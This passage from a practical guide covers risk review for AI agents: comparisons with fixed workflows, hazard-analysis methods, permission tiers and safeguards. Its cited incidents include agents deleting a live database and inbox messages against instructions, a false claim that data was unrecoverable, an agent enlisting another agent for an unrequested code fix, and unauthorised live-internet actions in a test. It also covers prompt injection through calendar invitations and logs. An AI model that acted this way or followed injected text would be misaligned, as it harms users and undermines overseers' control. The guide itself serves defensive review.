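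| Agent without the checker, up to 30 steps | 45.2% | 4.4% | $0.091 |
| Agent with the checker, up to 10 steps | 28.5% | 2.0% | $0.023 |
| Agent with the checker, up to 20 steps | 42.7% | 0.9% | $0.050 |
| Agent with the checker, up to 30 steps | 40.8% | 1.3% | $0.049 |

A reviewer should probably prefer the agent with the checker and 20 steps, even though it doesn't have the highest fix score. It breaks about a fifth as much as the agent without the checker, at a little over half the cost. Ten more steps brought no improvement.

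It is less clear how much of this gain requires an agent. When Asadli and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the whole problem at the start, so that it no longer had to choose which files to read, its fix score rose from 40.8% to 49.1%. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did better when it chose the files itself. GPT-5 mini's gain seems to have come from being able to edit, check and try again. Code could run that loop in a fixed workflow, but the study compared agents only with single calls.

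The agents' explanations of their repairs were also less accurate than those from the single calls, because they listed more correct settings as faulty. This matters if a person approves each repair after reading the explanation.

### One agent or several

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with six multi-agent designs. All seven used GPT-4.1 and answered the same 3,302 questions three times. The single agent answered 76.65% correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.32 points between runs. Only EvoAgent, which revises its agents' instructions as it works, did better. It averaged 79.70% and used 27% more tokens.

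The other five designs scored below the single agent in every run. One of them, ChatEval, has agents discuss an answer before settling on it, and it used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent. In a sample of 371 arithmetic problems from one run, ChatEval's final answer was wrong on 36 that the first agent had got right, and right on six that the first agent had got wrong.

EvoAgent's lead was steady from run to run, but nearly two-thirds of it came from one of the ten benchmarks. The lead disappeared on a separate set of 165 research tasks that require searching the web and reading files. Jarvis scored highest on those tasks, with 46.67% against 37.58% for the single agent, although Jarvis had trailed by seven points on the main test. Each design was run only once on the research tasks, so even a nine-point lead could be due to chance.

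*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, giving single agents and teams of agents the same limit on total steps to avoid unequal budgets. On financial analysis, a single agent averaged 34.9% and a team with a coordinator averaged 63.1%. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, the single agent averaged 56.8% and every kind of team did worse, with one falling to 17.0%.

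The financial questions split into parts that several agents can research at once. Building a wall in the game takes three short steps in order, and the teams spent their budget dividing work that didn't need dividing. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Their statistical model picks the best design for 87% of the combinations that weren't used to fit it, but it explains only about 37% of the variation in scores. A reviewer can use it to choose which design to test first, but not to predict the size of a gain. The evidence for software repair is even more limited, because each combination was tested on only 20 bugs.

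*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that researchers have derived such principles from tests without a user. When agents serve users, as the refund agent would, it puts the burden of proof on the multi-agent design.

### Why average success misleads

Of two agents that both succeed in 56% of cases, one might always solve the same 56 cases out of a hundred, while the other has a 56% chance on any case. The team could learn which cases the first agent handles and send the rest to clerks, but it couldn't do this with the second. The team has to run each case several times to tell the agents apart, because the average can stay the same while the errors move from one case to another.

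Success also falls as tasks get longer. METR, a research organization, estimates how an agent's success rate changes with task length, measured by the time a skilled person would need. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated success rate of 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% at 27 minutes. These figures date from late 2025, and newer models should manage longer tasks. A reviewer who hears that an agent can do five-hour tasks should still ask for its success rate at that length.

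One IBM developer in the study by Lee and colleagues used 80% as the minimum success rate for an IT agent, because below that "the agent is actively harming your system". Even 80% may be too low for the refund agent, since it would mishandle one customer in five.

The amount of work an agent does is also a poor measure of its results. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) describes a question that a simple workflow answered with one model call. An agentic workflow planned, produced two solutions and checked the result with a calculator. Its answer was equally correct but took six times as much energy. The network repair agents also tended to use every step they were allowed, even when the extra steps didn't improve the result. If a team reports how many messages its agent handled or how many tools it called, reviewers should ask how many cases it finished correctly without a person having to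 fix them.

### What companies deploy

Companies that use agents mostly limit how much the agents do on their own. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed developers of 86 systems that were in production or on trial, and studied 20 cases through interviews. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five.

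Of the 20 cases, 16 follow a structured workflow. For example, one system that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always checks coverage, then medical necessity, then risks, and the model works freely only within each step. Many systems that companies call agents are therefore close to fixed workflows. Only one case lets its agent explore without such limits, in an isolated environment where automated tests check the work.

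The developers said they chose these limits to make their systems reliable. This is evidence of what they believe works, but Pan and colleagues didn't compare tightly limited agents with freer ones. They also recruited participants partly through their own professional networks. They collected the data between April and November 2025, so developers may allow more steps now.

Only 39% of the surveyed teams had compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative, such as existing software or people doing the work. Of those, 83% preferred the agent. This is weaker support for agents than it seems, because all of them had already deployed an agent or were trying one out. A team that tested an agent and chose a web form instead would not appear in the sample.

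### Which tasks gain from an agent

An agent is most likely to be worth its extra cost when the choice of what to look at next depends on the last result. This is why a smaller model repairing a large network did better when it chose its own files. Agents also suit varied requests, as in the general-knowledge searches. They are more useful still if a test or simulator can quickly check their work, because they can then correct mistakes before anyone relies on the result. Several agents may do better than one if the work splits into parts that don't depend on each other.

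Agents gain little when the rules and the order of steps are already known. Fixed workflows did far better than agents on tax calculations and questions about company accounts. Needing tools is not a reason to use an agent, because code can call the same tools.

Most refunds follow known rules, so these results favour a workflow. An agent might suit disputed refunds better, but no simulator can show whether a customer is honest, so the agent would lack the quick check that made the network repairs safer.

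The studies are more useful for predicting the resources an agent will use than how often it will succeed. On average, agents used more money, text or time than fixed workflows or single calls in every comparison above that measured both on the same model, but the ranking by success changed from task to task. Three of the six multi-agent designs that Fu and colleagues tested used fewer tokens than the single agent, though they also answered fewer questions correctly on the main test. Many of the tests used models that are now old or small. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, researchers test retrieval agents almost entirely on six public sets of questions, with documents that never change. A shop changes its refund policy and products all the time. The tests also don't measure how customers change their behaviour once they learn which complaints get a refund.

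## Finding the worst plausible actions

If an agent is still an option after the comparison, the reviewers next list the most harmful actions it could plausibly take. An action is plausible if the agent's planned permissions allow it and the reviewers can describe how the agent would come to take it. They shouldn't leave out an action because they expect the model to behave well.

Teams easily slip back into relying on the model. One IBM developer interviewed by Lee and colleagues gave low priority to the risk of faulty tool calls because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". That may have been true of their model, but teams change models far more often than they change permissions, so a list based on permissions stays accurate for longer.

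*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that settles scheduling conflicts whenever someone edits a calendar. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. The agent couldn't empty the user's bank account, because none of its tools can access a bank. But an outsider could get it to email a false announcement to the whole company in the user's name by sending the user an invitation with an instruction hidden in the description. This action goes on the list of worst plausible actions even if the reviewers think it unlikely, because they consider likelihood later, when they rank the entries.

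### Listing the actions

The list needs a row for each action a tool can take, because one tool can often take several. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, by Khoo, Foo and Lee, gives the example of a connector that lets an agent both read proposed changes and add its own code on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The extreme case is an agent that controls a computer and browser. IMDA points out that such an agent can do whatever a person could do there, so the reviewers have to list every account logged in on the machine.

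For the calendar agent, the list might look like this, assuming that it works through the user's own account:

| Action | Identity | Data it reaches | Who is affected | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List events | The user | Every event, with all its details | The user and everyone invited | No: the agent has already read the details |
| Change an event | The user | Any event the user can edit | Everyone invited | Usually, unless people have already missed the meeting |
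| Send an email | The user | Anything the agent has read | Anyone with an email address | No |

Each column helps reviewers catch a different mistake. Teams often leave out actions that only read, but those actions give the agent information it could later leak. The identity matters because colleagues will assume the user wrote any email sent from the user's address. The agent has no tool for deleting events, but it could make an event useless by overwriting its title and time. Reviewers should therefore write down the possible effects of each action, whatever the tool is called.

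They then look at combinations of actions. With *n* actions there are *n* × (*n* − 1) ordered pairs, which is 6 for the calendar agent but 380 for an agent with 20. That is too many to discuss, so it makes sense to start with pairs where one action reads private data and the next sends data out. One of the IBM developers had found such a pair, a sales database with confidential records and a web search that would send the query to an outside company. The team let its agent use either one, but never both together.

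Finally, the reviewers should list what the agent can do through other agents. For every channel it can write to, they should ask who or what reads the messages. If another agent acts on them, that agent's actions belong on the list too. Agents can also work against each other. IMDA describes a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a second agent, set up to protect revenue, blocks the larger refunds.

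### Tracing untrusted content

The list shows what the agent can do, but the reviewers also need to know which of those actions an outsider could influence. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which the team maps every workflow and follows untrusted data through it. For the calendar agent, the trace starts with an invitation, which anyone can send to the user. The agent reads the invitation's text when it lists events. The software adds that text to the model's input, where it can affect every later decision the model makes. An outsider can therefore influence both the agent's changes to events and the emails it sends.

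If the agent's memory lasts between sessions, the trace has to continue into that memory, because an instruction that arrives on Monday may have no effect until the agent recalls it on Thursday.

The reviewers can use the same map for private data, starting where the agent reads it and tracing every way the agent could expose it. The agent could leak an appointment title by emailing it or by copying it into another event that colleagues can see. Teams tend to miss leaks like the second because the tool involved isn't meant for sending anything.

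### Rating likelihood and impact

IMDA lists factors that make harm more severe or more likely. Access to external systems appears under both headings.

| Factor | Affects | The calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error, and how much of the business depends on the agent | Impact | A missed team meeting matters little, a missed court date a lot |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Titles can reveal an illness or a job interview |
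| Scope of actions | Impact | Two of its three tools change or send something |
| Reversibility | Impact | The user can move a meeting back but can't recall an email |
| Access to external systems | Both | It can email anyone, and anyone can send it an invitation |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | It decides which meeting to move |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | It has to judge which meeting matters more |
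| Supplied or run by an outside company | Likelihood | If the company buys the agent, it may see less of how it works |
| Complexity of the system | Likelihood | It is a single agent, but colleagues may run copies of it |

IMDA doesn't weight these factors and says the list is not exhaustive. The factors will be more useful if the reviewers rate each action separately. A single rating for the calendar agent would be "moderately risky", which hides that almost all of the serious risk comes from one tool.

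Speed deserves its own line, because IMDA warns that agents can act faster than anyone can detect and stop them. A rough estimate of the damage from a repeated action is:

total harm = harm per action × actions per minute × minutes until someone stops it

If the calendar agent sends ten emails a minute and someone checks the log every half hour, it can send 300 before anyone notices. An embarrassing mistake that might be tolerable in one email probably isn't tolerable in 300.

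### Four routes to a harmful action

For each serious action on the list, the reviewers ask how the agent could come to take it. Four routes cover most cases.

| Route | What to ask | The calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | What if it misreads the task, or a tool returns something wrong? | It takes a client's only free hour for a routine slot and moves the meeting |
| Misuse by the user | What could a user make it do that the company wouldn't accept? | An employee has it move a rival's presentation again and again |
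| Prompt injection | What could an outsider achieve by writing something it reads? | An invitation tells it to send next month's schedule to an outside address |
| Going beyond what anyone authorised | What might it do to finish the job if nobody has ruled it out? | It finds no free slot, so it moves other people's meetings to make one |

Published lists divide the routes to a harmful action differently. Khoo and colleagues use three: the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool breaks. Their first category includes both the agent making mistakes and the agent doing more than it was asked. I think a reviewer should keep these apart, since a better model may make fewer mistakes and still do more than it was asked.

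*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, points out that many lists of risks put "prompt injection" and "unauthorised access" side by side, although the first is a source of harm and the second is a result. A team that mixes sources and results will count some risks twice and overlook others. Khoo and colleagues suggest writing every entry in the same form, naming the part of the system involved, how it fails and the harm that follows. An entry for the calendar agent could read: "The agent includes a private appointment in an email to colleagues (agent failure, email tool), which exposes the user's medical information."

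They also suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support. This shortens the list, but it suits an organisation's general risk register better than the review of one new feature. A team that applied it strictly could drop a harmful action that the feature's permissions allow because nobody has published an example.

It also helps to read through IMDA's five kinds of bad outcome: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. Unfair actions are the easiest to miss because each decision can look reasonable on its own. If the calendar agent always moves the meeting with fewer senior people in it, junior staff will have to rearrange their work more often than senior staff.

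### Four methods for finding hazards

Asking these questions about each item on the list will turn up many hazards, but reviewers tend to find the kinds they are used to looking for. Lee and colleagues found that developers noticed risks close to the product's function, such as wrong answers and broken rules, more readily than effects on jobs or on users' privacy. Nine of the 35 developers said they had little to go on except their own judgement. Safety engineers have several methods for getting reviewers to look for other kinds of hazard, and four suit a small review.

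The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the pre-mortem, an exercise for project teams. The person running the review tells everyone to imagine that the feature launched six months ago and ended in disaster. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down what happened, then they take turns reading out their answers. For the calendar agent, an executive's assistant might write that the agent moved a board meeting to make room for a dentist appointment. Someone from personnel might write that it told a whole team about a disciplinary hearing.

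People find it easier to explain a failure they have been told to assume than to criticise a colleague's plan, and writing separately keeps the most senior person from setting the direction. The exercise also brings out knowledge that isn't in any design document, such as which meetings nobody may move. But it will miss risks that depend on something nobody in the room knows, such as the fact that outsiders can send invitations.

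**Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).** Engineers use this method to go through a system part by part. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the usual steps:

1. List what each part is supposed to do.
2. List the ways it could fail to do it.
3. Find the causes of each failure.
4. Describe the effects, both on that part and on the whole system.
5. Score each failure for severity, for how often it is likely to occur, and for how hard it is to detect.
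6. Propose actions.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI and adds causes that a software team might skip, including tools that time out, a supplier's changes to its data format, and staff who don't know whom to alert. For agents, it also adds failures in planning and action. Applying the method to the calendar agent's first tool soon raises questions such as what happens if the calendar service returns only the first 50 events. The agent would treat busy times as free and book over existing meetings.

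The weakness is in the scoring. Teams usually rate each failure from 1 to 10 on the three scales and multiply the results to get a "risk priority number". Suppose the reviewers score two of the calendar agent's failures like this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails a private medical appointment to colleagues | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| Leaves an old room number in the event | 2 | 8 | 6 | 96 |

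By these scores, the team should fix the room numbers first. But the arithmetic has no real meaning, because the scores are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The result also depends on the choice of labels, so the team can't use it to decide what to fix first. If the team relabelled the top of its severity scale so that 9 became 100, the order of severity would stay the same, but the leak would score 800 and move to the top.

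The car industry relied on risk priority numbers for decades but has moved away from them. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* reports that the handbook published by American and German industry bodies in 2019 replaced the product of the three scores with a table. The team looks up its scores in the table, which gives a high, medium or low priority for action, with severity counting most. Reviewers of an unbuilt agent can only guess how often it will fail, which is another reason not to multiply the scores. They can rank the entries by severity, then by whether anyone could undo the harm, and use likelihood to settle ties.

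**System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).** An analyst who asks how each part might break can miss accidents in which no part breaks. A presentation published by INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft extended its landing legs, their sensors produced false signals. The software treated these as a sign of touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors were known to be sensitive, and the software met its requirements, but the requirements didn't mention the false signals.

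STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error, it is a worst-case method with five steps. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw who controls what and what feedback they get, look for unsafe commands, work out why each might occur, and derive requirements that would prevent it. The third step is the most useful in a short review. Thomas (2013), who later co-wrote the method's handbook, lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and the reviewers can try each one on every action in their list:

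| Type of unsafe command | The calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Safety requires it, but the agent doesn't give it | It moves a meeting and tells nobody, so a client waits in an empty room |
| The agent gives it when it is unsafe | It emails colleagues the private reason for the change |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It announces the new time before the change is saved, and the change then fails |
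| It stops too soon or goes on too long | It notifies three of eight people, or keeps moving the same meeting |

The last entry points to a hazard that would be hard to find by looking at one tool at a time. The agent starts work after every calendar edit. If two colleagues each have an agent, the first agent's change could create a conflict for the second, whose change creates a new conflict for the first. Both agents could work as designed and still keep moving meetings all night.

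Thomas also explains that a sound controller gives bad commands because its picture of the situation is often wrong. The calendar agent, for example, will treat a colleague as free if the colleague's appointments are only in a paper diary. A quick way to find such cases before anyone writes code is to ask what information the agent would need to act safely and whether any tool provides it.

Doshi and colleagues use a simpler version for agents. They list everyone affected, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one possible loss is a leak of private information. Other attendees value timely notice, so another is being told late. The researchers then look for behaviour that would cause each loss. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The user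 agrees to move the meeting, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the appointment. This happens even though the calendar and email tools both work correctly and no attacker is involved.

The results depend on the analyst. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a coding agent inside a typical AI company. They acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different structure and found different hazards, but regard this as normal for such methods, which record each judgement for others to check. This is a reason for a team to have two people do the exercise separately before comparing notes.

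To draw a **bow-tie diagram**, named for its shape, the reviewers write one bad event in the middle of a page, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They draw a line between the event and each cause or consequence, and mark on it whatever would stop the cause from leading to the event or the event from leading to harm. For the calendar agent, the event could be "a private detail goes out by email". The causes include a copied appointment title and a hidden instruction in an invitation, and the team could put a filter or an approval step in front of either. The consequences are that a colleague learns about an illness and an outsider learns about a planned takeover. The team can't block these, because nobody can recall the email.

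The diagram is worth drawing because it shows the gap on the right. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other industries, describes the bow-tie as quick, simple and focused on safeguards. It also warns that people tend to oversimplify and often use the diagram to write down what they already know. Lee and colleagues had each of their 35 developers draw one for a risk that the developer's team had already tried to reduce. That was a sensible way to study safeguards, but it also shows the method's limit, since the person drawing must already have a risk in mind. Carlucci and colleagues add that a bow-tie needs an identifiable event in the middle, which may not exist when control weakens gradually, such as when a user approves the agent's changes a little more carelessly every week.

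| Method | Starting point | What it is best at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem | An imagined disaster | Local knowledge, and worries that people keep to themselves | Anything that nobody in the room knows about |
| FMEA | Each part and its function | Dull technical faults, such as incomplete data or a timeout | Harm that occurs while every part works |
| STPA | Each command and its timing | Missing, mistimed and repeated actions, and clashes between systems | Anything left out of the drawing of who controls what |
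| Bow-tie | One known event | Causes and consequences that no safeguard covers | Events that nobody has listed, and gradual decline |

A small team doesn't have to do all four methods in full. It could begin with the pre-mortem, before the other methods narrow people's thinking, and then try the four types of unsafe command on every action that changes or sends something. FMEA is worth the time for tools that depend on outside suppliers. The team can then draw bow-ties for the two or three worst events and use them when discussing safeguards. This order is a judgement and isn't based on a trial. Whoever keeps the diagrams should restrict access to them, because they could show an attacker where safeguards are missing.

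### How Anthropic reviewed its incident-response agent

Clinton's account of the agent that Anthropic uses during security incidents is valuable because it gives both the worst outcome the reviewers foresaw and what the agent later did. The agent does the paperwork when an engineer gets paged at two in the morning. Its three tools let it read production logs, use the company's Slack chat system to open a channel and run the response, and draft a report afterwards. The team asked four questions about the proposal.

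| Question | The team's answer | What a fuller list might add |
|---|---|---|
| What untrusted content does it take in? | None, only the company's own logs and internal chat | Production logs often record text that outsiders sent |
| What can it do, and on whose behalf? | It reads widely but writes only new documents and chat messages | A chat message can set another agent to work |
| How far would the damage spread if it went wrong? | Mildly sensitive log lines could appear in a locked channel | A faulty change to the code could reach customers |
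| What can the team see? | Every action reaches the security monitoring system, so surprises surface in minutes | Somebody has to be awake to respond |

For the third question, Clinton multiplies scope by severity. Scope ranges from one exposed file to the whole organisation, and severity from an oddity to a true incident. The product is a quick way to compare proposals, but like other products of ranked scores, it is misleading if taken literally.

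The team approved the agent, and it ran without surprises until November 2025, when a move from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 led to the unrequested code fix. The agent had found the cause of an incident in an error report, and the engineer on call hadn't arrived. The agent had no permission to change code, but it could post in Slack, where a coding agent took requests and uploaded changes for a person to review. The incident agent asked the coding agent to write the fix, an action missing from the list.

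The reviewers could have foreseen this without predicting what Opus 4.5 would do, by asking who reads Slack messages and adding the coding agent's actions to the list. If the coding agent arrived in Slack only after the review, the original list was correct but had gone out of date, which is a different mistake and needs a different fix.

Clinton later revised the worst case to the agent uploading a code change that contained a line from the production logs. This still seems too mild. The agent might also misjudge the cause and ask for a fix that makes the outage worse, and a tired engineer might approve it during the incident. Human review makes that less likely, but the risk reviewers should list it before they decide how much the safeguard helps.

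The episode ended well, and Anthropic now uses this kind of communication between agents routinely. Clinton takes it as evidence that limits on access and actions work even when the model does something new. That conclusion is fair, but it rests on a single incident.

### Whether trusted content makes an agent safe

Under his first question, Clinton advises that if an agent takes in no untrusted content, its "agent-specific risk is near zero" and the team should move quickly. This advice has some merit, because without untrusted content an outsider has no way to inject instructions, which removes one of the four routes.

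The other three routes remain open. The incident agent read nothing its reviewers considered untrusted, and it still did something they hadn't foreseen. The calendar agent leaked a medical appointment its user had typed in. Teams also misjudge which inputs they can trust. A web server's log, for instance, usually includes the addresses visitors requested, and a visitor can put any words into an address. Unless Anthropic removed such text, an outsider could have sent messages to the agent through the logs.

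Clinton may mean only the risk of attack, and he does ask three more questions. His team also asked all four about the incident agent, even after answering "none" to the first. Reviewers would do well to do the same, because if they take the advice literally and hurry after the first answer, they will spend the least time on internal agents, which tend to have the widest access.

### Checking the list against real incidents

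A team can test its list by asking whether it would have included something an agent has already done elsewhere. Two well-documented incidents are useful for this test.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs for its users. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. It had also ignored an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", as SFist (2025) reported from Lemkin's screenshots. No report suggests that an attacker was involved.

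A list based on the agent's permissions would have put this action near the top, because the agent could reach the live program's database while working on a version under development. The instructions forbade the action, so a list based on them would have left it out. Replit's chief executive said this should never have been possible, and the company began separating development and live databases automatically.

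The incident also shows how to fill in the column about undoing an action. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he later recovered it by hand. A less persistent user might have believed the agent and lost the data. The reviewers should write down who would reverse an action, how, and whether that person would depend on the agent for information. They should be equally careful with the agent's statement that it had "panicked", because a model can produce a convincing explanation of its behaviour afterwards that isn't true.

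The second incident happened during a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI for dangerous behaviour. In July 2026, AISI gave agents a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that nobody had authorised, some of which targeted real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. It says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

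Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that AISI had turned off the models' safety filters, so the rate is weak evidence of how a commercial product would behave. AISI's technical report, which he quotes, leaves open how far the model understood that its targets were real. Scientific American reported that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't escape from anything. On an action list, a tool that can send anything to any address has "anyone" in the column for people affected. That entry would have covered all 19 actions without any theory of the agents' goals.

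The figures also show why the reviewers shouldn't rely on a model's record. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and the remaining two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A team that had tried only the other five models might have concluded that agents don't take such actions.

Even with the right model, a short trial can miss a harmful action. If every run had the average chance of 10 in 122, or about 8%, 20 runs would pass without one 18% of the time (0.918²⁰). A team would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an action that happens once in a hundred runs. A smooth pilot tells the team something about how often the agent misbehaves, but the harmful action should stay on the list for as long as the permission exists.

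## Limiting the agent's actions and judging the safeguards

Once the reviewers have a list of harmful actions, they decide whether the agent may take each one alone, only after a person approves, or never. In their Agentic Delegation Policy, Arora and colleagues call these three tiers autonomous, advisory and prohibited. Their code review agent may read code changes without approval, may draft comments for a developer to accept, and may never merge a change into the main program. No one, including a manager, can lift a prohibition by later instructing the agent to take the action.

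### Sorting actions into tiers

Published advice conflicts on irreversible actions. Arora and colleagues give irreversible high-stakes changes as an example of what to prohibit, while IMDA would let an agent make payments, send messages and delete data once a person approves. The scoring that Dayos used for its IT tickets helps a team decide because it covers whether a person could realistically review each step, as well as severity and reversibility. If a person can see what matters and has time to look, approval is an option. Otherwise, an approval step adds a click without a real review, and the team has to choose between letting the agent act alone and forbidding the action.

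| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Proposes a fix and adjusts it until the user confirms | A reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Finds the probable cause and proposes a fix | An engineer approves before anything runs |
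| 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing | All of the work |

These are Dayos's own figures. The agent judges each ticket's complexity before resolving it or passing it on, so a misread ticket could end up in the wrong tier. A reviewer should ask whether the agent's login would then let it change permissions. Dayos also counts access requests as fully reversible, but a person may already have read the files by the time an administrator withdraws access. An impostor who obtains a password reset will confirm that the fix worked.

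OCBC's Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on clients' wealth but never lets them make decisions, even in simple cases. This makes sense for the bank because an error about any client could matter, and staff have to read every memo anyway. However, the bank doesn't save the time that Dayos saves on its easiest tickets.

For the calendar agent from the previous section, the reviewers might sort the actions like this:

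| Action | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| See when people are free | Alone | It happens too often for anyone to check, and it reveals no titles |
| Read event titles and descriptions | Never | They contain private details, and outsiders can hide instructions in them |
| Move a meeting between colleagues | Alone, up to ten a day | The user can move it back |
| Move a meeting with an outside guest | After approval | The guest may already be travelling, and the user can check the few such cases |
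| Send guests a standard notice of the new time | Alone | Code writes the text, so it can't give a private reason |
| Write its own email | Never | Nobody can recall it, and the standard notice does the job |

The table puts a single tool in several tiers. A team can do this if code can check the condition that separates the tiers, such as whether every guest works for the company. "Important meetings need approval" would be a poor rule because the model would decide which meetings are important.

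A company with hundreds of tools may want a model to sort them into tiers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a model that read tool descriptions and sorted the tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the ban should have stopped. A model could draft the tiers, but a person needs to check them.

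The policy should also specify when the agent must stop trying. Arora and colleagues point out that "keep trying" is a requirements decision, and their hospital discharge agent stops if missing chart data remains unresolved for two hours.

### Ranking the safeguards

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction had not removed the agent's permission to delete. Clinton advises teams worried about an agent deleting a database to remove the delete action from its tool list.

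Removing a tool works only if the agent has no other route to the same result. Clinton warns that an agent without a tool for deleting a database could still delete it through an engineer's browser or command line. Permissions can also be wider than they look. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that many users had let its coding agent, Claude Code, run any program written in languages such as Python. This in effect permits almost any command, because a program can do the same things.

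The table ranks the common safeguards from strongest to weakest. No study has compared all of them, so the order is a judgement.

| Safeguard | How heavily to count it | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool or permission | Fully, once the team has checked for other routes | The agent acts through a browser, a command line or another agent |
| Spending or rate limit enforced by code | Fully for the total, not for any one action | A harmful action within the limit |
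| Isolated environment | Heavily for damage to other systems | Misuse of any connection that remains |
| Restricted outbound connections | Heavily for leaks | Data leaves through an approved destination |
| Undo | Only for actions that somebody has reversed in a test | People have already read the data or acted on the mistake |
| Automated check by a second model | In part, according to its measured miss rate | Harmful actions it misses, and useful work it blocks |
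| Human approval | In part, if the conditions below hold | The person approves without noticing the problem |
| Off switch | Only for harm after somebody notices | Everything the agent did before then |
| Instruction in the prompt | Not at all for serious harm | The agent ignores or misreads it |

**Spending and rate limits.** An agent with a limit on each action also needs a limit on the total. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, runs a payroll agent whose total bank transfer can't exceed a ceiling set before each monthly run. For the calendar agent, a limit of 20 notices a day would have cut the 300 emails in the earlier example to 20, though those could still be wrong.

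**Isolated environments.** Clinton's rule is that the environment where an agent runs should never hold a credential worth stealing. In Anthropic's remote sessions, a separate proxy adds the login details to each request, so a hijacked agent can't copy them. The agent can still use the proxy to do anything the login allows, so the login still needs narrow permissions.

**Restricted outbound connections.** Clinton calls a list of approved destinations the strongest control against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent then has nowhere to send what it steals. However, the same website can host both a company's private files and public ones. Inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped it, but a list of approved websites might have allowed it, since programmers often need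 such sites.

**Undo and the off switch** both depend on somebody noticing the problem. Clinton cites a survey in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider, which is far too slow for an agent. He recommends preparing separate switches that let staff disable one kind of action, one group's access or every connection at once. The team also has to decide who may use them, which the next section covers.

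**Automated checks.** Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested a system that pauses an agent when its next action lacks information, confirmation or authority. In a preliminary test across 144 scenarios, it blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and let authorised work proceed in 75–92% of cases, so it obstructed up to a quarter of legitimate tasks. Missing about one hazardous action in ten may be acceptable for an agent that schedules meetings, but not for one that runs payroll.

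To judge the residual risk, the reviewers can first count only the limits that hold whatever the model or the approver does, which are the first four in the table. If the company couldn't accept the remaining worst case even once, the team should take away more permissions, because another check would only make the same harm rarer. With the tiers above, an attacker who took over the calendar agent could move ten meetings and send 20 standard notices a day, which most companies could accept.

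### How well people catch bad requests

Human approval needs more scrutiny than the other safeguards because teams rely on it so often. In an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

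The testers caught 13.6% of the commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check its default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and real users might be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

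Yan found a much higher catch rate among 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of those actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action, another saw only the actions that a model had flagged, and the third wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories.

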